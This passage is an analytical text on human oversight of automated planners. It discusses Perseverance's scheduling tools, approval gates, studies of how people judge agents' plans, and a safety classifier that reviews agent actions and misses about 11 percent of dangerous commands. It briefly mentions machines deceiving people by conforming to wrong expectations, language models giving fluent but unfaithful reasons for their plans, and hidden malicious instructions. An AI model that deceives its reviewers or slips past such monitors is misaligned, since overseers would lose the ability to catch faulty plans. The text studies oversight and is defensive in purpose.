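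The formula counts the burden on the machine but leaves out the person's effort in understanding the explanation and what the person fails to learn when the machine does as they expect. A surprising plan prompts a question, and the answer may correct a mistake on either side. Kulkarni and colleagues mention the extreme case, in which a machine deceives people by conforming to their wrong expectations. Behaving as expected is a good choice when the detour is small and the misunderstanding is harmless, but explaining is better if the misunderstanding could affect a later decision.

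### Explanations for Perseverance's scheduler

The Perseverance team on Earth uses a program called Copilot to schedule the rover's day. Copilot takes activities in order of priority and gives each a start time, which it never changes during that run. It also schedules the heating that activities need and the periods when the rover's computer is awake. If Copilot finds no valid time for an activity, it leaves the activity out. Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien (2020), in *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, describe Crosscheck, a tool they designed to explain these failures.

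Copilot uses the same method as the planner aboard the rover, whose processor is too slow for a more thorough search. When it fails to schedule an activity, that doesn't prove the activity couldn't fit. Suppose two hour-long measurements both need the rover's arm. The one with higher priority may start at 10:00 or 11:00, and the other only at 10:00. If Copilot puts the higher-priority measurement at 10:00, it can't schedule the other, although both would fit if the higher-priority one started at 11:00.

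Crosscheck first looks for the point where the activity became impossible to place. It runs the scheduler again with the failed activity and only the top half of the activities that came before it. If the activity now fits, that point is in the lower half. Crosscheck keeps halving the range this way, so it can search 64 activities in about six runs.

It then looks for the constraints responsible. Each constraint permits certain periods of time. Crosscheck first checks whether any constraint permits none, then whether any two have no period in common, then any three, and so on. It stops at the first conflict it finds, so the explanation stays as short as possible. In the example with the arm, the conflict is between the second measurement's time window and the arm's availability. The user could widen that window or restrict the other measurement to 11:00. With realistic plans, the largest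 conflict Agrawal and colleagues saw involved three constraints.

A shortage of energy has no single cause, so Crosscheck lists the earlier activities by how much energy they used. In the 2020 version, this list could mislead because it included activities from before the battery was last full, which could not have caused the shortage. Agrawal and colleagues planned to remove those activities.

During development, the team held weekly test sessions with the science planners who would use the tool. According to Agrawal and colleagues, users could usually tell from the failure notes alone what to change. New users would need more training, because some of the terms were unfamiliar to people without a scheduling background and users had to know that Copilot works in order of priority.

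Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues (2021) reported in *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* that Copilot was in daily use by March 2021, with Crosscheck as part of the ground system. In a 2025 talk, *Simple Planner on Mars2020*, Connell, Reich and colleagues still presented Crosscheck as the tool that shows the scheduling steps and explains failures. They also said that it was often harder to agree on the new process and earn trust in the system than to develop it.

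According to *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), the rover's planner usually starts activities as early as their limits allow, even when this wastes energy. Experienced operators might instead expect it to save energy on heating or on keeping the computer awake. Hazelrig and colleagues recommend showing people such biases so that they can work with them. But the software also contains hidden workarounds for heating problems, and the rover can seem to disobey the laws of physics. Knowing the planner's biases doesn't help users understand this behaviour, because no display shows its cause.

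All these accounts come from people who built or introduced the system. They are good evidence that a mission could put such explanations into daily use, but none reports how many faulty plans Crosscheck helped people catch. Crosscheck mainly explains why a requested activity is missing from the plan, and the person who requested it is likely to notice its absence anyway. Agrawal and colleagues say that when the scheduler puts an activity in an invalid place, users can usually infer the missing constraint from the schedule, but this works only if someone notices that the place is wrong.

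### Whether explanations help people find faulty plans

A study of oversight has to include faulty plans and count how many people reject. Overall accuracy isn't enough, as this invented example of 100 plans, 20 of them faulty, shows:

| Result | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plans accepted, out of 80 | 60 | 76 |
| Faulty plans rejected, out of 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 70 | 80 |

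With explanations, people make more correct decisions and probably report more trust, but they let through 16 faulty plans instead of ten.

Chakraborti and colleagues came fairly close to the right test. They asked 27 participants to judge whether a robot's route was the best one. Participants gained 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one and five for each explanation they requested. The researchers warned them that they would lose 400 points for choosing a route the robot couldn't follow, but included no such routes, so the study didn't test whether explanations help people reject them. Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the route was the best one on their own map, which suggests people can't always tell when a plan matches what they know.

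More recent studies often reward or measure something other than detecting faults. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes an experiment with 131 people in two groups, one of which received explanations through a language model. Participants earned a bonus based on the value of the best plan they reached. This is a useful test of whether explanations help people find better plans, but someone can score well without ever detecting a fault. The researchers also kept only participants who had opened the explanations at least once, so the results can't show how often people would look for them unprompted.

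*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) uses better measures. In a randomized trial with 70 people, the researchers tested separately whether explanations helped participants recognise the causes of an agent's failures and whether they affected satisfaction, trust and mental effort. But diagnosing a failure is easier to start than detecting one in advance, because the person already knows that something went wrong.

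Ratings of explanations are a poor substitute for such tests. In *PlanGlow* (2025), 24 people used a system that writes study plans, along with two other AI tools. They rated the system significantly better than the others at explaining the reasons for its recommendations, but reported no significant difference in how well they could revise the plans to suit their needs.

### When a good explanation supports a bad plan

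A convincing explanation may lead people to accept a bad plan, which would add to automation bias. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) reports that people are already poor at judging plans by appearance. It examined 129 cases in which most users preferred the less helpful of two plans. In one case, a maths problem, the preferred plan looked well structured but led to the wrong answer, while the rejected plan was correct but ended with an unnecessary step. Some faults appeared only when somebody carried out the plan, such as a web search that returned an irrelevant page. The study is about how plans look rather than how they are explained, but an explanation could easily make a weak plan look more orderly.

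People can check a contrastive explanation by inspecting the second plan and testing it with a validator. This protects against a false claim about the alternative, but it doesn't catch errors in the model that both plans depend on. If warming takes 25 minutes but an engineer typed 40, the planner will still calculate that driving closer would take 100 minutes, and the validator will confirm it, although the rover could finish in 85.

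A better explanation would also state which assumption decides the comparison and how much it would have to change to reverse the result. Here, the drive fits if warming takes 30 minutes or less. An engineer who remembers it taking 25 minutes would then have a reason to object. The explanation therefore helps people find errors in the model, as well as supporting the plan when the model is right.

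The alternative must also be strong. If the planner finds only an inefficient plan that includes the drive, the original looks better than it is. The tool in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* addresses this by repeatedly changing the problem and replanning until it finds a competitive alternative, judged by duration and number of actions. It also lets users compare explanations based on two different planners. That makes the comparison fairer, but it can't reveal a consideration missing from the model both planners use.

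### Language models that explain their own plans

When a language model explains its own plan, the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the plan. For example, a model asked why the rover doesn't drive closer may answer that there isn't enough time, without having planned the drive or calculated how long it would take. That answer may still be correct, but the model can give an equally fluent reason for a faulty plan. If it has misinterpreted the task, the same error can affect both the plan and the explanation.

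*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) compares two planners. One is a solver that returns either a correct plan or a report that none exists. The other is a language model whose plans may break the rules or miss the goal, and one version of it also explains its plans in ordinary English. The researchers write that an improvement in trust would be a reason to train language models to explain their plans. This is the wrong test for oversight, because more trust in a planner that can be wrong is an improvement only if people still reject its faulty plans.

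It is safer to use the language model only to translate the person's question into a constraint and to put the result into readable prose, while a planner and a validator work out the answer. The person should see the constraint as well as the prose, because the translation can still be wrong. If no formal model exists, the person can ask the language model to write out the alternative plan in full, with a duration and a cost for each step. The person can then check the figures against the machine's records and add them up separately.

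## Reviewing and approving a plan

Someone who understands a plan still has to decide whether the machine may carry it out. An "Accept" button is enough to make an approval gate, but building a gate that stops bad plans is much harder, and a team can run one for years without learning whether it stops them.

### What a working gate contains

Suppose the plan for the rover with the cold camera reaches a reviewer. Software should already have checked the stated constraints, which leaves the reviewer to judge what the model doesn't cover:

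| Part of the plan | What software checks | What the reviewer judges |
|---|---|---|
| Warm the camera | The camera is warm before the picture | Whether 40 minutes is realistic on such a cold morning |
| Take the picture | The target is in the camera's view | Whether it is the right rock, and whether the team can spare the older picture that this one overwrites |
| Transmit | The transmission ends before the orbiter leaves | Whether 20 minutes of slack is enough |
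| The whole plan | The charge never falls below 15 percent | Whether the plan does what the scientists wanted |

The reviewer should see the results of the automatic checks and a note of what the checks don't cover. Otherwise, the reviewer could easily mistake "all checks passed" for "this is a good plan". The display should also mark any irreversible step (here, the picture) and list what has changed since the last approved version.

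It helps if the team agrees beforehand on what justifies refusing a plan. A broken constraint clearly does. So does a plan that meets the goal as written but not as intended, or one with a risk that nobody with the authority has accepted. Reviewers should also be able to refuse a plan because they lack the information to judge it. Without that option, a reviewer who can't tell whether a plan is safe will probably approve it because they found nothing wrong.

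After approval, the software should store that exact version and run only that, apart from changes within limits the team has also approved. The approval should lapse if an important assumption fails. If the battery starts the morning at 50 percent instead of 70, for example, the same plan would end at 10 percent, below the minimum. The team should send a refused plan back with the reason, written as a new constraint where possible, so the next draft doesn't repeat the fault.

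*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate of this kind in an open-source Microsoft prototype whose language-model agents browse the web, run code and handle files. The system shows its plan as a list of steps, each with a title, details and the name of the agent that will do it. Users can edit the steps, ask for changes in ordinary English or request a new plan, and nothing starts until they press "Accept" or type the word. If the system needs a different plan during execution, it has to ask for approval again. The designers chose plain sentences over a small computer program, which can express more complicated plans but would have been harder for most users to review.

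### Accepting a risk openly

Reviewers often have to approve plans that might fail, because refusing them all would stop the work. *Roving on the Edge*, by Maimone, Verma and colleagues, describes how the Perseverance rover's operations team handled such decisions in 2025. The team separates risks to the hardware from the risk of a fault, in which the rover halts an activity and the team may need one or more sols to recover.

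On 14 July, scientists wanted to grind a patch on a rather small rock called Drakes Point. The engineers thought the rock would probably turn when the arm pressed on it. They discussed whether this could damage the rover and decided that it risked only a fault. The rock moved and the arm stopped, but by then the drill had gone deep enough for the instruments to study the patch. In March, the scientists had been so interested in a rock called Great Mountain that the team tried to grind it even though its surface was more uneven than the guidelines allowed. The drill's supports slipped early on, and the rover made no patch.

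The success at Drakes Point and the failure at Great Mountain don't settle whether the reviewers were right to approve each plan. In both cases they identified the likely failure beforehand and accepted the risk, as a review gate should require. But a guideline has no effect if reviewers always waive it for scientific interest, so it is worth counting how often they waive each one.

An approval can also cover only part of a proposal. Before the team sends major new software to Perseverance, it polls the approvers at a formal review. For the 2025 update, engineers couldn't finish testing the driving software because they had removed wheel motors from the test rover for another purpose. The project postponed the review from 5 May to 17 June, but the engineers still needed more time. It then approved the update on the condition that new driving features stay switched off until the engineers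 had tested them. The engineers had to finish testing any changes that couldn't be switched off first. A reviewer can also approve part of a plan, such as warming the camera, without approving taking the picture. Magentic-UI offered only approval or rejection, and four of the twelve people who tried it asked for a similar third option.

### The drives that Claude planned

In December 2025, experienced rover drivers reviewed routes that Claude, Anthropic's language model, had drafted for the Perseverance rover. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the rover followed Claude's waypoints along the rim of Jezero Crater, driving 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December (sols 1707 and 1709 of its mission). A waypoint is a fixed location where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. Human drivers had set rovers' waypoints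 for 28 years, usually no more than 100 metres apart.

Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that the engineers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and gave it data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude analysed orbital images and, according to JPL, also had data on the slope of the terrain. It identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, joined ten-metre segments into a path, and revised the path over several rounds. It then wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format engineers had developed for an earlier Mars mission.

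The engineers ran the commands through a simulation and reviewed the route themselves. Both organisations say that the simulation tracked more than 500,000 variables, but they differ on what it tested. JPL says that the engineers used a virtual replica of the rover to make sure the commands were fully compatible with its flight software. Anthropic says that the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route. One simulation could do both, but commands that are compatible with the software can still send the rover into sand. The number of variables is also a poor measure of how many kinds of mistake the simulation could detect. Neither organisation reports that the simulation found a fault.

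The human drivers changed part of the route using ground-level images that Claude hadn't seen. According to Anthropic, the images gave them a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor, and they divided the route there more precisely than Claude had. Anthropic calls the changes minor and doesn't say whether the original route would have put the rover in danger. But sand is a serious hazard for rovers, and Spirit got stuck in it in 2009 and never got out.

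This is hard to reconcile with JPL's statement that the AI used the same imagery and data that human planners rely on, and created the route "without the input of human route planners". JPL may mean only the orbital data used to draft a route, which would be consistent with Anthropic's account but would still leave out the images that led to the correction. The quoted phrase can describe the draft but not the final route, if Anthropic is right that the drivers changed it.

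The successful drives are also weak evidence of the draft's quality, because the rover followed a corrected route and its navigation software can steer around obstacles between waypoints. Nobody drove the uncorrected route for comparison.

Anthropic reports that the engineers expect this method to halve the time needed to plan a route, but it gives no measured hours and doesn't specify whether that time includes human review. The team has good reason to want to save time. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people left the rover's robotic operations team between September 2024 and December 2025, reducing it by 53.2 percent, and that budget cuts allowed the project to replace only 40 percent of the lost staff. But review depends on people who can recognize a dangerous patch of sand, and departures make them scarcer too. Reviewers shouldn't be expected to work twice as fast even if Claude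 does draft routes that quickly.

### How people judge agents' plans

The rover drivers were experts with better images than the planner had. Most people who approve an agent's plan have neither advantage. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well 248 people recruited online could judge six plans for everyday tasks, three of which had flaws. The language model GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the plans and carried them out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plans and others couldn't. Within each of these groups, some could correct the agent's actions while others only watched.

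Participants said whether they trusted each plan to give a correct outcome. These are the results for the 63 people who could change neither the plan nor its execution, with the percentages for flawed plans calculated from the researchers' published scores:

| Task | Researchers' rating of the plan | Participants who trusted it | Runs with a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency trades | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
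| Check and pay a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set and change an alarm | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Book return flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

On average, participants trusted flawed plans almost as often as sound ones (86 versus 87 percent). The clearest case is the currency plan, which put both trades in one step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it always missed a trade. The tutorial had explained this rule, but the plan looked orderly and mentioned both trades.

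The credit card plan worked in 78 percent of runs despite its flaws, so trusting it was often reasonable, and the study somewhat overstates how much trust was misplaced. The plan for Japan was sound, but the agent usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, which nobody could have caught by reading the plan. When people couldn't edit the plan, letting them correct the agent's actions raised the success rate for this task from 6 to 23 percent.

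Editing helped only slightly with the currency trades. Between 10 and 13 percent of participants who could edit the plan got both trades done. Their edits also lowered the average quality of the three sound plans from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Taking part in planning increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and lowered people's confidence in the plan. It did not make them significantly better at telling which plans to trust.

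The experiment has limits as a test of approval gates. People who couldn't edit a plan couldn't refuse it either, so their answers show what they believed rather than what they would have approved. The money was simulated, and a good plan or correct result earned a bonus of only £0.05. Models newer than GPT-3.5-turbo would probably make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones could be harder to spot.

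Mozannar and colleagues report a much larger benefit from human involvement, but they used language models in place of people. Magentic-UI completed 30.3 percent of 162 research tasks alone and 51.9 percent with a simulated user. The simulated user had a human-written plan for each task and could comment on the system's plan, help when asked, and answer the question if the system gave no answer. It supplied the answer in 18 percent of tasks. The result shows that good information helps an agent, but it doesn't measure how well a person can review a plan.

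The researchers also watched twelve people use Magentic-UI for an hour, with three tasks running at once. Participants often edited plans to add their own preferences, and four found it easy to put a plan into words. Three complained that the system hadn't incorporated their changes. Three trusted results despite doubting how the system got them, including one who noticed it looking up aquarium prices somewhere other than the official website. The researchers didn't include faults for participants to find, so they couldn't measure how many would be missed.

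Experienced programmers also take shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used software agents at work. Many worked hard on drafting plans with the agent, partly to have less to review afterwards. Some then treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done, and checked it instead of the code. Others relied on passing tests or a quick look. In unfamiliar areas, developers tended to trust the agent because they had no basis for disagreeing, and one had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier.

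Checking the plan instead of the code is risky because an agent can depart from a good plan, as with the trip to Japan. One developer, who was working on part of a larger system, still read and approved every line of code. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do, and most interviewees gave agents fairly small tasks. The interviews took place in July and August 2025. They relied on people's own accounts of what they did and did not measure how many errors their shortcuts let through.

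### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias can affect a person's judgment of the first plan they see, while approval fatigue is a loss of attention that develops as requests accumulate. Reducing the number of requests should therefore help with fatigue but may do little for bias. The participants who trusted the currency plan judged only six plans, in random order, so fatigue is unlikely to be the main reason they missed the flaw.

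Evidence on fatigue comes from Claude Code, which long asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that people eventually stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97 percent of permission requests, and suggests that manual review can become habitual. In auto mode, a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and dangerous) reviews most actions instead of the user.

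The 97 percent figure doesn't show this by itself, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent of the requests if that share were safe. The website Hyrax reports the results of a more direct test by Anthropic, which used 1,053 dangerous commands. Human testers blocked 143 of them, or 13.6 percent, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89 percent. People blocked about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed steady.

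These numbers come from the company that makes the classifier, so an independent test would be more convincing. A classifier that blocked every command would score 100 percent, so a fair comparison also needs the share of safe commands that people and software each blocked. The drop from 17 to 5 percent fits approval fatigue well. But even 17 percent is very low, and fatigue from earlier requests can explain only part of it.

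Hyrax also reports that users rejected 39 percent of plans, compared with 3 percent of permission requests, and infers that developers read plans carefully. This is plausible, since plans are longer and less frequent than permission requests. But people may reject a plan because they have changed their minds, and a high rejection rate doesn't show that they are rejecting the right plans. Participants in the study by He and colleagues edited many plans and made some good ones worse.

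### Fewer gates and better information

The simplest remedy is to ask people for approval less often. If attention falls during a session, one decision about a whole plan should get more thought than the fiftieth decision about a command. But this might achieve little alone. In Anthropic's test, even early in a session, people let through about five out of six dangerous commands.

A better approach is to base approval requirements on risk. In Magentic-UI, developers label each type of action as always, sometimes or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval, and scrolling a page never does. The effect of clicking a button varies, so a language model judges whether each click needs approval. Half of the twelve participants thought the system shouldn't have asked before adding items to a shopping basket, while several wanted it to ask before making payments. One also wanted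 it to ask before sending emails.

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a similar arrangement at Nuro, a self-driving technology company. An engineer there built a prototype that approved the routine 90 percent of an agent's actions and sent anything sensitive to a person, who would then face about five requests instead of 50. This is a customer story published by the vendor, so it shows that a company tried the arrangement but not that it was safe.

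When software decides which actions people review, they don't see the dangerous ones it lets through. The classifier in Anthropic's test missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The programmer Simon Willison points out this 11 percent miss rate, though he agrees that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour. He worries most about malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. A team can look for such failures by having someone regularly review a random sample of the actions the software approved by itself.

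Reviewers also need information that the planner didn't have or didn't use. The rover drivers noticed the sand ripples because they had ground-level images, and might well have missed them if they had checked Claude's route against only the orbital data it was based on. To get a second opinion, one developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave the same prompt to two agents, and felt more confident when they agreed. As with voting on translations, comparing agents can expose a random mistake but not one that both make.

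People can also learn about a plan from a trial run. He and colleagues suggest displaying the action that each step will trigger, so that people can see the plan's effect before they approve it. For the currency plan, the display would have shown one trade when the user had asked for two. They haven't tested this, but almost anyone could compare the displayed actions with the request, without having to interpret the plan's wording.

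### Testing a gate with inserted faults

An experiment on people who build plans could plant faults for them to find, and a team can test its approval gate in the same way:

1. Take real plans that have passed the automatic checks and put one fault in each, such as a wrong duration or a picture of the neighbouring rock.
2. Run the automatic checks again and set aside any plan that they stop, since it wouldn't reach the reviewer.
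3. Mix the others with ordinary plans at the normal gate, under normal time pressure. Tell reviewers that such tests happen, but not when.
4. Have someone else keep the list of test plans and withdraw each one after the decision, so that none reaches the machine.
5. Count both the faults that reviewers missed and the sound plans that they refused.

Suppose a team reviews *N* plans a year and a fraction *f* of them contain a serious fault. If the automatic checks stop a fraction *a* of the faulty plans, and the reviewer stops a fraction *r* of those that remain, the number of faulty plans approved each year is

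*N* × *f* × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *r*)

In this invented example, the team reviews 1,000 plans, of which 5 percent are faulty. The automatic checks stop 60 percent of the faulty plans. For simplicity, nobody refuses a sound plan.

| | Reviewer stops 70% | Reviewer stops 20% | No reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty plans submitted | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stopped by automatic checks | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Stopped by the reviewer | 14 | 4 | 0 |
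| Faulty plans approved | 6 | 16 | 20 |
| Approved plans that are sound | 99.4% | 98.3% | 97.9% |

The poor reviewer lets through almost three times as many faults as the good one, but the share of approved plans that are sound (last row) hardly changes. Even with no reviewer, it is about 98 percent, because most plans were sound to begin with. A long run of successful plans is therefore weak evidence that the review catches faults.

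A perfect test result also proves less than it seems to. If the reviewer misses a fraction *p* of faults, the chance of no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with that result at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

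| Inserted faults, all caught | Miss rate still possible | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

In the invented example, 20 faulty plans a year get past the automatic checks. A reviewer who catches all 20 inserted faults could still have a miss rate of almost 14 percent, which would let through nearly three of the 20 faulty plans each year. Showing that the rate is below 5 percent takes about 60 inserted faults without a miss. But if the team inserted all 60 in one year, the reviewer would see 80 faulty plans instead of 20 and might become more alert than usual. It is better to spread the tests over a longer period, or to run some of them in training, though people may behave differently there.

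The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the real faults. Testing a reviewer on sixty wrong durations gives little evidence of whether they would notice the wrong rock. If the two Claude-planned drives are treated as independent trials of the whole process, then by the same calculation their success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 78 percent. The real rate is surely far lower, but the reasons to think so are the simulation, the drivers' review and the rover's own navigation, not the two successes.

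When a reviewer misses an inserted fault, the team should ask what would have revealed it. If a rule would have caught it, such as a minimum warming time in cold weather, software can check that rule from then on. If the reviewer needed a picture or measurement that wasn't shown, the display should include it. If the reviewer had all the necessary information and still approved the plan, the team should look at how many other plans that person had approved that day.

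## Letting the system change the plan within set limits

When a team approves a plan, it can also decide which changes the software may make later without further approval. NASA's Perseverance rover has worked this way since 5 October 2023, when a program called the On Board Planner took over its daily schedule. The planner sets when the rover wakes, warms its equipment, works and sleeps, within limits that people on Earth send with each plan.

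### From fixed times to permitted ranges

For more than two years after landing, Perseverance followed a master sequence, a list of commands that started each activity at a fixed time. Parjan and Gaines explain in *In OBP We Trust* that this format couldn't express timing constraints or dependencies between activities. To be safe, human planners allowed extra time and energy for each activity, and the rover usually left some of both unused. A study of the older Curiosity rover found that activities under-ran their allocations by 28 percent on average.

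The team now sends a plan file instead:

| | Master sequence | Plan file |
|---|---|---|
| Start of an activity | A fixed time | A window of permitted times |
| Links between activities | A fixed order | Conditions, such as "only after the drive" |
| Naps and heating | Fixed times | Times the planner works out from temperature and charge |
| Battery | People check the predicted use beforehand | The planner applies limits on charge and peak power |
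| If an activity ends early | The rover waits | The next activity starts earlier, or the rover sleeps |

People still decide what the rover does. A plan file holds up to 100 activities, and each one runs command sequences that staff have prepared. The planner adds the heating and waking periods these activities need, but no others. According to Hazelrig and colleagues, the team also rules out plans that could lead to completely different days, such as one where the rover might drill a rock instead of making a planned drive.

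### How the planner builds and repairs a schedule

The On Board Planner has two parts, a scheduler and a controller. The scheduler works through the activities like this:

1. It takes the activity with the highest priority.
2. It calculates when that activity could run without breaking its time window, its dependencies or the rover's resource limits.
3. It puts the activity at one of those times, or leaves it out if there are none.
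4. It moves on to the next activity and doesn't go back to change earlier choices.

Like Copilot on the ground, the scheduler can therefore miss a schedule that would fit everything. The designers accepted this because the rover's 133-megahertz processor also runs the rest of its software. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) says that a modern phone has 50 times as much computing power. By never going back to change earlier choices, the scheduler can finish in an estimated 30 seconds or less.

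Priorities therefore determine the order of the search as well as the importance of each activity. In the earlier example of two arm measurements, the scheduler put the more important one at 10:00, although it could have waited until 11:00, and dropped the other, which could start only at 10:00. If operators gave the less flexible measurement the higher priority, both would fit, but the planner would then keep the less important measurement if only one could run.

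The scheduler takes time to run, so an activity scheduled to start immediately would already be late. It therefore schedules nothing new to start within a short period called the commit window. The controller handles activities that are already due in that period. Engineers also developed a window that adjusted to the expected length of each calculation. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, reports that they kept a fixed window because the gain didn't justify the extra software and testing.

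The controller handles flexible execution, checking once a second whether the next activity can start. It can start an activity early if the rover is idle, or delay it if an earlier one is still running or the equipment is too cold. If an activity has waited too long, the controller vetoes it, which cancels that start and returns the activity to the scheduler.

Replanning takes much more computing, so the scheduler runs only when:

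- a new plan takes effect;
- the rover wakes up;
- an activity fails or stops early, or the controller vetoes it;
- an activity ends much earlier or later than scheduled;
- a timer expires, about once an hour while the rover is awake.

A separate limit on how often the scheduler can run protects the processor time that other software needs.

### One early finish and one late one

Suppose the rover has three activities. The drive must wait for the measurement to finish, and the picture must wait for the drive. All the numbers are invented:

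| Activity | Expected duration | Permitted start | Scheduled start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure a rock | 60 minutes | 10:00–10:30 | 10:00 |
| Drive | 90 minutes | 10:30–11:30 | 11:00 |
| Take a picture | 20 minutes | 11:30–13:15 | 12:30 |

The drive must stop by 13:00 even if the rover hasn't arrived. The controller vetoes an activity after a 15-minute wait, and the scheduler runs again if an activity ends at least 30 minutes early or late. For brevity, this example leaves out the hourly replanning and starts with the rover's equipment already warm.

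On the day, the measurement takes only 45 minutes, but rough ground stretches the drive to 130:

| Time | What happens | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|
| 10:45 | The measurement ends 15 minutes early | The controller pulls the drive forward from 11:00 |
| 12:30 | The picture is due, but the rover is still driving | The controller pushes the picture back |
| 12:45 | The picture has waited 15 minutes | The controller vetoes it, and the scheduler moves it to 13:00 |
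| 12:55 | The drive ends | The controller pulls the picture forward |
| 13:15 | The picture is finished | The rover can go to sleep |

A master sequence might have allowed 75 minutes for the measurement and 105 for the drive. The rover would have waited from 10:45 until 11:15, then stopped at 13:00 with 25 minutes of driving left. Instead, the planner used the time saved on the measurement for the drive, and nobody on Earth had to approve the change.

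If the ground had been even worse, the drive would have stopped at 13:00 without reaching its destination. A person had already set the condition for taking the picture. If the drive only has to have *finished*, the rover takes the picture from wherever it stopped. If the drive must have *completed with success*, the planner drops the picture.

A third condition is met when an earlier activity has either finished or not been scheduled. Parjan and Gaines describe tests with a chain of four activities, A to D, in which B ran so long that C no longer fitted. When D required C to have finished, the planner dropped D too. With the looser condition, D went ahead. This can stop one failure from cancelling the rest of the day, but only a person can judge whether D is still safe and useful without C. For example, a drive that follows arm work should require the rover to have stowed its arm.

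If a condition refers to an activity that is missing from the current plan and the two before it, the software treats the condition as unmet, even if the condition was that the activity should *not* have run. A mistyped reference will therefore usually prevent the activity that has the condition from running, instead of letting it run unchecked.

### How the team tested the planner

Development began in 2016, seven years before the planner took control. Each kind of preparation gave the team different evidence, and none of it could rule out trouble in conditions that nobody had foreseen:

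| Step | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of the scheduler | Every calculation ends | Whether the schedule suits conditions missing from the model |
| Tests against requirements | The software does what its specification demands in the tested cases | Whether the specification has left out a situation |
| Old plans run with the new planner | How it handles realistic days | How it handles days unlike any so far |
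| Trials on Mars | The test results apply to the real rover | How it handles rare events |
| Staff training | People have learned the new procedures | How they will handle a failure that nobody taught them |
| Phased release | The effects of a few new freedoms in normal use | The effects of conditions that haven't yet occurred |

Engineers proved that the scheduler always stops by showing that the size of the input limits the work in each part of the calculation. They replaced a numerical search for heating times with a constant-time table lookup. Their model of the running time has terms that grow with the cube of the number of activities, so doubling the activities multiplies those terms by eight.

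Parjan and Gaines report that the tests of the first release covered 154 requirements in 32 groups. The team found and resolved 57 anomalies, some by giving operators a new rule instead of changing the software. Several of the critical anomalies concerned heating. Reich and Chien later counted 35 groups, 182 test cases and 139 requirements or guidance items. The two sets of totals come from different dates and may use different categories. Neither set measures how many of the possible situations the tests covered.

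Requirements can also be wrong. Engineers had planned to wait until the second release to let the scheduler draw on a longer list of activities. Tests of the whole system then showed that plans covering several sols needed more activities than expected, so the team moved the feature to the first release.

The team decided against formal Monte Carlo testing, which runs a plan many times under randomly varied conditions, because it already had plans and data from about 500 sols on Mars. Reich and Chien say such testing would have been critical if the planner had been in use at landing. Real data is probably a better guide to ordinary days, but Monte Carlo testing would still have been useful because random variation can produce combinations of faults and temperatures that never occurred in those 500 sols.

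Perseverance ran three trials between May and July 2023. The first lasted about 30 minutes and used dummy activities that moved nothing (Waldram 2025, *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*). The second added communications, sleep and heating. In the third, the planner controlled the rover for a whole sol of real work. By the calculation used earlier for inserted faults, three successes in three independent trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63 percent. The trials are useful mainly for showing that the rover behaved as it had in a much larger number of tests on Earth.

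More than 150 staff took a seven-session course with over ten hours of material. In August 2023, the teams rehearsed normal operations with a nearly identical rover on Earth. They fully met every objective except one, about heating during the switch from one plan to the next, which they partly met. For about the first six months of real use, an expert in the planner's behavior joined the daily planning team, until other engineers could take over the work.

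The first release let activities start earlier or later and take more or less time, but kept them in the same order. The second release let the planner change the order, extend drives and add optional activities if time and energy allowed. The operators had all the features they wanted by May 2024.

Some features never went into use because the team thought they weren't worth the work of testing and operating them. One would have let people set a preferred time for an activity, which MAPGEN's users had also wanted.

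The team also listed in advance the conditions that would make it consider going back to the master sequence. These included planning shifts that stayed at eight hours or longer, gaps in command checking, and almost any odd heating behavior. Writing such criteria before a release is good practice, since people who have spent years on a system may otherwise find reasons to keep it running.

### Results on Mars

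Chien reports that by 25 September 2025 the planner had executed 384 plans covering 656 sols. The rover had carried out 11,864 activities and driven 17.4 kilometres under the planner's control. A later abstract by Chien (2026), also called *Trusted AI on Mars*, gives more than 400 plans and 700 sols by December 2025. These totals show that the team relies on the planner, but the rover would have driven and taken pictures under the old method too.

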